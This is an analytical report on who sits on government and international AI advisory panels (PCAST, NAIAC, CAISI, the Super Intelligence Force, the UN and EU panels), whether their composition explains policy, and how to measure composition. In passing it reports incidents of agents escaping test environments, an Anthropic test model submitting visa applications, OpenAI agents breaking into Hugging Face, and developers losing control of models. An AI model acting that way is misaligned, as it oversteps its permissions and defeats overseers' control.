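People who build chips and models know some things that professors don't. If the White House wanted AI chips to report their location, to make it harder for smugglers to resell them abroad, Huang and Su could probably say within minutes whether this is feasible and roughly what it would cost. DeWitte and Mumgaard know how long it takes to get a new kind of reactor approved and built, which matters if the government wants data centres to supply their own electricity. Companies publish only part of this knowledge, and some of it goes out of date within a year.

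This is a good argument for having industry on the council, but a weaker one for filling it with chief executives. Taylor points out that the industry members of earlier councils usually led research or technology at their companies. A head of research at Google or Meta would know more about how models fail than the chief executive, and would probably own much less company stock.

Most of the members' technical knowledge is also about computing and energy, and none of the 13 is known for evaluating whether a frontier model can break into networks, help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developers' control. Brin probably comes closest, since he came out of retirement in 2023 to lead Google's response to its AI rivals. If PCAST had to advise on the ambiguous model, he might ask how many attempts the testers allowed. Huang could identify the hardware the model ran on, but that wouldn't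 help determine whether 45% or 55% was the better estimate.

Members also have money at stake in policy. "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest," said Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in a statement R&D World quotes. Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, but those donations are tiny next to what members could gain or lose from policy. Nvidia had revenue of $216 billion in its last financial year, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI. Oracle, the only company with two seats, has a partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years. Huang's fortune was about $137 billion in late March. If nearly all of it is Nvidia stock, a policy that cut the company's value by 5% would cost him almost $7 billion.

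Under the FDA's old $100,000 limit on members' investments, most of the council would have to sit out discussions of AI. Federal ethics law is more flexible because it mainly covers matters that affect particular companies or a particular industry, and it allows waivers. A waiver would be easy to defend for a chip designer advising on chip security, but much harder for Zuckerberg advising on whether the government should be able to block the release of Meta's models.

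Some of the members' interests conflict. Nvidia and AMD sell competing chips, and Meta and Google compete to build the best models, so the members might check one another's claims about competition policy. But nearly all of them benefit if companies build AI quickly. The council has few people without a stake in whether to slow down, and no obvious counterweight to the members who benefit from speed.

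### Two panels that went quiet

Congress set up a panel with a much broader membership, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Under Trump's order, PCAST's members should have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", as quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*. A president can rewrite that order at any time, whereas NAIAC's criteria are set by statute. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the commerce secretary must choose people with broad, interdisciplinary expertise, including from universities, companies in various sectors, civil rights and disability rights groups, and federal laboratories. The law also requires the committee to advise on whether the government is dealing adequately with ethical, legal, safety and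 security issues.

The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed the first 27 members in 2022. By their listed employers, 12 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and one worked for a software trade group. Seven came from universities and seven from nonprofits or the labour movement. None came from a federal laboratory, so even criteria in a statute don't guarantee that every listed group gets a seat. Industry had nearly half the seats, but members such as the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the law professor Frank Pasquale and Amanda Ballantyne, who ran a technology institute for the AFL-CIO union federation, had much less reason to want a particular product launched.

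NAIAC's members had more varied backgrounds than PCAST's, but not much more experience with safety testing. Most NAIAC members worked on the management, law or social effects of AI. The four members the U.S. Department of Commerce added later had backgrounds in government, university administration and public policy.

In January 2025 the committee drafted a report for the new administration, in which the members offered to meet officials to hear their priorities and reminded them of the committee's mandate from Congress (NAIAC, 2025). It is unclear whether anyone accepted the offer or whether the committee has met since. The first members' three-year terms ran out in 2025. The law exempts NAIAC from the two-year expiry that applies to most advisory committees, so it can exist indefinitely, but a commerce secretary can still stop its work by appointing nobody.

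The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, set up in April 2024, advised on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Its 22 members included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Huang and Su, so Trump wasn't the first president to seek advice from chip company bosses. Unlike Trump's panel, the board also had civil rights leaders, a governor, a mayor and the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. It presumably lost all its members when the department dismissed its advisory committee members in January 2025, and there is no clear sign that anyone has revived it.

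### The government's own testers

Neither panel could run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does that work. It recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report in La Nación.

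CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall left after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer who directs CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting head (Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman should understand how to validate a measurement, but he also has to run the rest of the institute.

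Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Thomas Lind, head of policy for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, planned to leave, and described his departure as a further loss of technical expertise. CAISI also lost Paul Christiano's help with model evaluations when he joined OpenAI's board.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Former officials instead told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress had been asking why since August.

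The move could make testers more influential. An evaluator who reports directly to the president's science adviser has a better chance of stopping a bad decision than one whose report is waiting at the Commerce Department. Some supporters also hope the change will bring more money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury results that embarrass the industry. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell without published evaluations. The government's voluntary system for reviewing new models is similarly opaque. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) cites people familiar with an August meeting who said officials had told companies that the government would not release the framework publicly.

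### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force. All four trained as lawyers.

| Leader | Office | Earlier career | Job on the Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Corporate lawyer; head of the Securities and Exchange Commission | Overseeing the White House accord, with Cairncross |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Senate lawyer; solicitor general of Virginia | Law enforcement and responsibility |
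| Emil Michael | Head of research and engineering at the Pentagon | Chief business officer of Uber | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz | Critical infrastructure |

They have a lot of oversight expertise, but none is an AI researcher. Clayton's years at the securities regulator should help him design rules on what companies must disclose and when. He told the Wall Street Journal that he expected mechanisms "developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries". Kupor's old firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and his former colleague Andreessen sits on PCAST. Kupor will probably find those companies' view of the world familiar, though these ties don't show that he favours them.

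Stan (2026) emphasised in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its leaders keep the powers of their own offices, however, which makes the Force stronger than it sounds. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies and take them to court. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

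These borrowed powers could also discourage companies from reporting security problems. Ferguson is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped their test environments, while Michael is designing a system in which AI developers give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. A company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible if another leader of the same group could use the report in a case against it. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by limiting how they can use voluntary reports, and Michael could propose similar limits.

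The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. The charter treats industry as the main manager of AI risks and allows for an extension or a handover to an agency, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Other members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. If those two can vote, the Force could fall under the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees.

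Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the force's leaders began by warning AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. But no new laws or rules defining late notification were discussed at the meeting.

At the same meeting the Force commissioned the PCAST study, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last phrase seems to include the danger that a model escapes its developers' control, where the council's members have the least obvious expertise. Sacks, who will lead the study, was one of the main architects of the administration's AI policy, so he will be assessing risks that this policy may have increased. He will also take part in the group that receives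 his findings.

Sacks could get help from Kratsios, his co-chair, who would also supervise the three CAISI officials from the White House and could give the council the centre's unpublished test results. The council could also bring in outside evaluators. The announced plans for consultation are less encouraging. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds civil liberties advocates and law enforcement. Neither list specifically mentions independent researchers who test models, although some might be consulted as public interest groups.

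The most concrete result so far is at the Justice Department, which announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* summarises the founding memorandum, under which the task force will coordinate AI-related investigations and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists representatives from the FBI and seven other parts of the department, all legal or investigative. When the Associated Press asked about AI testing in early November, the White House still described the PCAST study only as commissioned.

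### Did the advisers make the policy?

The order of events only partly supports the popular explanation that technology investors and executives talked Trump into his AI policy. The Week's *AI* gives a version in which Trump followed Sacks's advice when he repealed Biden's AI safety orders, loosened controls on chip exports and threatened to sue states that regulated AI.

| Date | Decision or promise | Where the advisers were |
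|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's AI order | Sacks has no government role |
| January 2025 | Trump repeals the order | Sacks is in office; PCAST has no members |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | PCAST has no members |
| May 2026 | Trump postpones an order on AI and cybersecurity | Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks have just spoken to him |
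| June 2026 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic | Sacks is no longer involved day to day |
| October 2026 | The Super Intelligence Force starts work without discussing new rules | PCAST receives its request for a risk study |

PCAST's members can't have shaped the early decisions as a council, because the council did not exist yet. According to House Science Committee (2026) documents, OSTP led the work on the Action Plan, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments. Sacks may well have influenced the details of policy in 2025, but Trump's party had promised the repeal months before Trump appointed him. "PCASTs typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them," said Deborah Stine, who staffed the council under Barack Obama. On this evidence, Trump picked advisers who already agreed with him.

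The strongest case for influence comes from May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had proved extremely good at finding security flaws, and officials were considering a government review of new models before release. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) noted that officials had already described some of the plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Trump then postponed the order. According to Axios, Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had all spoken with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

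That gap is much shorter than the one between most appointments and policies, so the calls probably made some difference. Still, Trump had been saying similar things about China for more than a year, and the callers may only have reminded him of what he thought. The episode is also weak evidence that a seat on PCAST matters, because Zuckerberg and Sacks had seats but Musk reached the president without one. Huang, too, had lobbied Trump in person over chip exports in 2025, before his appointment. A place on an advisory panel may reflect the access that people this rich and well connected already have more than it adds to it.

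The June decisions are hard to explain by who sits on PCAST, since its membership hadn't changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models and created what Axios called a licensing regime, which could eventually reach other developers. Trump had at first been determined to free AI from government, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed the shift mainly to what the new models could do. The concerns that reached the administration came from Amazon, which, like Anthropic, has nobody on the council, and they went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. This weakens the cynical explanation that Anthropic was restricted because two of its competitors, Google and Meta, were represented on the council and it was not.

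Cabinet members and personal contacts therefore explain more of the record so far than the council does. PCAST's risk study will be a better test of the council's influence, because the administration has already put its starting position in writing. A recommendation that industry should keep managing the risks would only repeat the Force's charter, so its adoption would be little evidence of influence. If the council instead recommended compulsory testing of frontier models and Trump agreed, there would be good reason to think the advisers had changed his mind, unless another incident had changed it first.

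## Expert panels of the United Nations, the European Union and other governments

One president picked every member of PCAST and could replace them all. Panels that serve many countries need selection rules those countries will accept, so they usually limit how many members can come from one country or region, and some also exclude people who work for AI companies. Three such panels now assess frontier AI, and their rules differ considerably.

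| | UN panel | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report's advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 | Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations |
| Who appoints them | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission | Each country or organisation picks its own |
| Required expertise | "Outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields | A doctorate or equivalent experience, in areas such as model evaluation | Left to whoever nominates |
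| Company ties | Allowed if disclosed, with at most two members from one employer | No job or contract with an AI provider | No limit in the panel's published description |
| Powers | Publishes assessments but can't recommend policy | Can alert the regulator to a risky model and ask it to obtain information | Comments on drafts |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, co-chairs the first panel, belongs to the second, and chairs the report that the third advises on. Because he is involved with all three, their agreement about a danger is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

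### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the founding text of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the panel a narrow role. The panel publishes one report a year summarising existing research, and it can add shorter briefs. It can't cover military AI. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but they can work for an AI company.

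More than 2,600 people applied to join the United Nations' AI panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*, so about one in 65 got a seat. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, but the United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, the Inquirer reports. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian member, citing his links to a state-owned bank. The assembly voted on the list as a whole, so countries could not reject individual candidates.

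The United States and China have two members each, the most the rules allow. That limit is based on nationality, not workplace. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least seven of the 40 members work mainly at American universities or companies, including Iran's Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon and Senegal's Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton.

Four members of the UN's AI panel work mainly at big American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, questions whether the panel can be protected from these companies' influence. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

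The panel gets less frontier knowledge in return than one might expect. The DeepMind member leads work on AI research and healthcare, and the Microsoft member runs a lab in Kenya that applies AI to social problems. Of the four, probably only Meta's Maximilian Nickel, who leads research on alignment and the governance of frontier AI, has a job close to judging the ambiguous model. Admitting company staff doesn't bring in people who test dangerous capabilities unless the selectors look for them.

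Negotiators disagreed more about the panel's independence from governments than about its independence from companies. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say over nominations, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. The rich countries mostly won. The AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Member states were also unwilling to let the UN's digital technology office run the secretariat. The office coordinates it anyway, but the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

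The panel's members wrote its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in about three months. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and that it includes no declarations of individual members' interests. They also think the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members.

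Bengio's role as co-chair makes it plausible that the panel's membership explains this emphasis. But the report also covers misinformation, on which the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, has campaigned for years, and children's rights, in which another member, Sonia Livingstone, specialises. A panel of 40 has a member interested in nearly every topic, so a match between a member's interests and a chapter proves little. Tucker and colleagues say only that readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the membership. They ask the panel to publish records of its deliberations and show where members disagreed, which would help settle the question.

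The panel's report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue can't regulate anything, so any effect would have to come later, through what governments do in their own countries. It is too early to credit the panel with a decision.

### The red lines of 2019

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Roughly half, depending on how one counts, came from business associations and companies, including Google, IBM and SAP. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

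The group's first task was to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger later wrote in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that Ala-Pietilä had gently asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable", and that many industry members, along with others who wanted a positive vision, had then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. The April 2019 guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

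This account comes from one member, who lost the argument he describes. It is still better evidence than most claims about who took part, because it identifies a draft, an objection and a changed text. It also complicates the view that these disputes set industry against everyone else, since Bergmann worked for a company and some of the objectors did not.

The defeat lasted only two months, until the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025. The group's membership was nearly identical in April and June, so industry's share of the seats can't fully explain why the group avoided the idea of a ban in its April document.

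Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, criticised the June recommendations for paying too little attention to power, in particular to who controls the computing infrastructure that AI depends on. Google's membership in the group might explain this, but the Commission had also asked for advice on investment and trustworthy AI, and that request could have led a group of professors to neglect the subject too.

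The preamble to the AI Act refers to the group's 2019 guidelines and repeats their seven principles for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight and transparency. But a preamble doesn't bind companies, and the Commission may have liked the principles because they matched what it already wanted.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act creates separate bodies for experts and interested parties. Companies can join an Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Commission appointed the other body, a scientific panel of independent experts, on the same day in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose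 models, and makes their declarations of interest public.

Each of the 27 EU countries, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets at least one seat if a qualified national applies, and none can have more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries. In the European Commission's list of members, every country except Liechtenstein has a seat, and seven have the maximum of three. Another 11 members come from elsewhere, one short of the limit.

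Much of the panel's frontier experience came from the people in those 11 seats. Jacob Hilton and Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, which researches the safety of AI systems. Several Europeans have similar backgrounds, including Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. These people would notice that the testers had allowed only one attempt at each break-in. Many of their colleagues, who study law, ethics or other branches of computing, might miss it.

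The ban on company ties is stricter than the UN's rule, but it mainly covers current ties, so former employees can join and bring their old outlook. Members can also come from the same circle outside industry. The University of Cambridge reports that five of the 60 are current or former members of one research centre in Cambridge. The UN panel's limit of two members per affiliation would have applied only to the three who still work there.

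Apollo Research is the most awkward case. It has agreed to place six people inside OpenAI, and two panel members, Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix, have held senior roles at Apollo. The Commission's call for applicants barred members from having a contract with a provider, but it is less clear whether an employer's contract counts. Excluding evaluators who need access to companies' models would remove some of the panel's best experts. It would be better for them to stay and recuse themselves from votes concerning OpenAI.

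The panel's main power is the qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*, any member who suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU can start preparing an alert without waiting for the Commission to ask. Sending it requires a majority of all members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the alert lets the Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and request measures to reduce the risk. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

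If 12 members understood the two test scores well enough to be alarmed, they would have to persuade 19 others. This protects companies from alerts based on one group's hunch, but it makes the experts' ability to explain themselves as important as their knowledge. If 20 members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, such as the second team's results. The AI Office can refuse, for example because it doubts the information would be secure.

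On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert. The panel's influence on any decision is therefore unproven, though it had existed for only five months by then. If it sends an alert, the Commission's response will be much easier to trace than the effect of a UN report.

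### Nominees for the International AI Safety Report

Britain started the International AI Safety Report around the time of its AI summit in November 2023. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the original advisory panel as nominees of the UN, the EU and the 30 countries invited to the summit. The nominees were to advise the chair on the report's content and promote its findings at home.

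Governments chose the nominees, so the panel included several senior science officials. Canada sent its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, who researched the molecular biology of the heart. Australia sent Bronwyn Fox, a materials scientist who was chief scientist of the national research agency. Brazil sent a machine-learning professor. Nemer and Fox would know how to weigh scientific evidence and whom to call in their governments, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether the testers should have used better tools.

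That matters less than it would on the EU panel, because Bengio and a large team of independent researchers write the report and decide what goes in it. For the February 2026 edition, the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback. A nominee could point out an error about her country's language or laws, or pass on a complaint from her government, but she couldn't veto a paragraph.

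This division avoids much of the conflict between representation and expertise, because specialists can write the report while governments still see the drafts. The drawback is that governments haven't committed themselves to the conclusions. The report has given summits and officials a common source to cite, but it makes no policy recommendations, so its effect on any particular decision is hard to identify.

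### Britain's technical staff

As well as appointing advisory panels, Britain hired people to test AI models. In 2023 it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose outside advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute has offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, far more than civil servants of similar rank usually earn.

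An adviser who attends a few meetings a year can recommend giving a model ten attempts at each simulated cyberattack, but an employee with access to the model can run those tests and tell a minister the result. Britain's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Working with current models also keeps the staff's knowledge up to date, which would be difficult for a professor without access.

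There is stronger evidence that these testers changed something than that any of the three panels did. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had fixed weaknesses in their safeguards that British and American government testers had found. These are the companies' own accounts and reflect well on them, and the changes were to safeguards, so they don't show that the institute could stop a launch. The institute has no legal power to do that, and it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

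Employees also have conflicts. Someone who came from OpenAI may hope to go back, and a civil servant can't contradict a minister in public as freely as a professor can. Outside advisers are therefore still useful for checking whether the institute's conclusions follow from its tests. But a government with advisers and no testers would have to rely on the company for the 45% figure.

### Scientists on China's committees

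China's best-known official expert body on AI is a national governance committee that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. Its chair, Xue Lan, is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The committee published eight principles for AI governance that year, one of which is that AI should be safe and controllable. It published a set of ethical norms in 2021. Scientists have also lectured on AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. Gao Wen of Peking University did so in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025.

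Chinese scientists clearly have access, but the evidence about their influence is thin. The committee's main documents are public, but its discussions and its members' financial interests mostly aren't, and outsiders can't compare what a scientist recommended with what officials had already planned. When a committee calls for controllable AI and a leader later uses the same phrase, the leader may have taken its advice, or the committee may have put an existing priority into technical language. Officials presumably also choose lecturers whose views they already know.

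The two Chinese members of the UN panel show why Western rules on company ties would be hard to apply in China. Haitao Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* (2026). Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, whose founders included the provincial government and Alibaba. An EU-style ban might or might not exclude Wang, depending on how it treated a laboratory with both government and corporate backers. Membership of the UN panel does not show how much either man influences Chinese government policy.

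### Representation, independence and current knowledge

A panel will have trouble combining wide representation, no ties to AI companies and up-to-date knowledge of frontier systems. According to estimates in the UN panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Together, the two countries have 10% of the panel's seats. People who have tested frontier models are probably concentrated in a few countries too, and many of them work for AI companies.

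Representation brings knowledge to a panel, though it is sometimes treated as a purely political concession. A researcher in Uganda is more likely than one in California to know how a chatbot's safeguards fail in Luganda. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A member from such a country can at least explain the panel's findings to its ministers in terms they trust.

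Representation did not win the support of the United States, the country that matters most for frontier AI, which voted against the panel despite having two members on it. It probably did help with the 117 countries that voted in favor, and China and the developing countries had both asked for a larger voice. Whether that goodwill is worth some loss of frontier expertise depends on what the panel is for. Goodwill is badly needed by a body that must describe the evidence in a way most governments will accept, while a body that must decide within a week whether one model is dangerous needs people who can read the transcripts.

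The pace of AI makes the problem worse. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer between annual reports. Days after the Geneva meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made part of the panel's account of what agents do out of date. An annual report is still fast for a body of this kind, since the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment.

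While governments were still negotiating the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that each working group publish a report and update it six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. Halving the interval would cut the growth between publications to roughly two to three times, but it would also leave less time for review. The 40 part-time members already held more than 60 online meetings to produce the first report.

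The UN panel could get more up-to-date knowledge without changing its membership. Its founding text allows it to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, so a small group could question people who test frontier models, including company employees, before the full panel decides what to publish. The members would still need enough technical knowledge to notice when one of these people left something out, which the EU panel is better equipped to do.

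## Measuring whether composition explains policy

A serious test of whether a panel's composition explains its decisions starts with rules for describing the members, preferably written before anyone looks at the decisions. It then has to estimate what different members would have done. Matching a few members' biographies to a few decisions afterward doesn't show that the members caused them, because some match is almost certain on a panel of 40.

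### From biographies to categories

The quickest way to describe members is by employer. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of company ties in language technology research, used text patterns to sort authors' affiliations. It counted abbreviations such as "GmbH" and names such as OpenAI as industry, and words such as "University" and all unclear cases as non-industry. Other people can rerun rules like these and get the same result, but the rules will understate industry's share if some of the unclear cases are actually companies.

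People don't always disclose all their affiliations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a policy paper didn't disclose company affiliations for five of its 17 authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. A researcher who recorded affiliations from the policy paper alone would have missed the ties of 29% of its authors.

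Many experts also fit more than one category. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI, lists Yoshua Bengio under both academia and the technology industry, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, under academia alone. It labels Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, "Academia, formerly Tech Industry". A researcher who allows only one category per person must ignore one of Bengio's ties. Allowing several categories keeps both ties, but the category counts then add up to more than the number of people.

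The word "formerly" also covers very different cases. Someone who left a company last month may still own shares in it and have friends there, while someone who left ten years ago may have neither. Paul Christiano has worked for a company, founded a nonprofit and advised the government, so three careful coders could assign him to three different categories. It is better to record present employers, past employers with dates, investments, funders and type of expertise separately, and to combine them only when a claim requires it.

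Two people should code every biography independently, because the hard cases are judgment calls, but their raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose they sort the first 13 members of PCAST, the president's science council, into industry and academia, and differ only on the physicist John Martinis, a professor who also works for a start-up. Their agreement rate would be 92%, but a coder who labeled all 13 members "industry" without reading the biographies would have matched that rate.

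Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, compares the coders' agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is also 92%, so kappa is zero. Now suppose the coders use four categories (technology company leaders, investors, energy founders and academics) and also disagree about Fred Ehrsam, because he co-founded both the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and an investment firm. They agree on only 85% of the members, but kappa rises to a fairly good 0.73.

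### How diverse is PCAST?

Blau's index measures diversity across categories as a single number, 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of members in category i. It is the probability that two members drawn at random with replacement belong to different categories, so it is zero if everyone is in the same one.

R&D World counts seven of PCAST's 13 members as technology company leaders, Ehrsam and Marc Andreessen as technology investors, and Martinis as the only academic. David Friedberg is a third investor, and Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard founded energy companies. The index is therefore 1 − (49 + 9 + 4 + 1)/169, or 0.63. Other reasonable ways of classifying the same people give very different results.

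| Categories | Members in each | Blau's index | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company leaders, investors, energy founders, academics | 7, 3, 2, 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| The same, with Ehrsam as a technology company leader | 8, 2, 2, 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Industry, academia | 12, 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| The same, with Martinis as industry | 13, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The council's defenders could truthfully report a score of 0.63 and its critics a score of zero, depending on how they categorise members, so comparisons between panels make sense only if the categories are the same. NAIAC, the AI committee that Congress created, also scores 0.63 when its first 27 members are sorted into industry (13), universities (7) and nonprofits or labour (7). By those categories, PCAST scores 0.14, and the council from Trump's first term, with eight university scientists and seven people from industry,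 scores 0.50.

Blau's index also doesn't depend on which group is in the majority. A council of 12 professors and one chief executive would score 0.14 too, though its advice would probably be very different. And the index weights every member equally, even if two of them do most of the talking.

The categories used to code members should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that PCAST will favour building AI quickly because its members profit from it, coders should record who profits, and the difference between a chip company and a fusion company hardly matters. If the claim is that the council can't judge safety tests, coders should record who has run such tests. None of the 13 members is known for having run one, so the council has no diversity on that measure.

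### Political balance on federal committees

In *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, Feinstein and Hemel (2020) studied composition across the whole American advisory system, which has more than a thousand committees. They drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served between the 1997 and 2017 fiscal years. To estimate each person's politics, they used a database that scores donors from about −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative) based on which candidates they give money to. These scores predict fairly well how donors answer survey questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion.

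Research assistants spent several hundred hours matching the names, checking, for instance, that the Howard Berman on an immigration committee was a law firm's senior adviser and not a rabbi in Boston. Only 1,081 people in the sample, or 43%, had made the two recorded donations needed for a score. The others may have been less partisan, in which case the results exaggerate how partisan advisers are. Feinstein and Hemel suspect that many of the unscored people had strong political views anyway.

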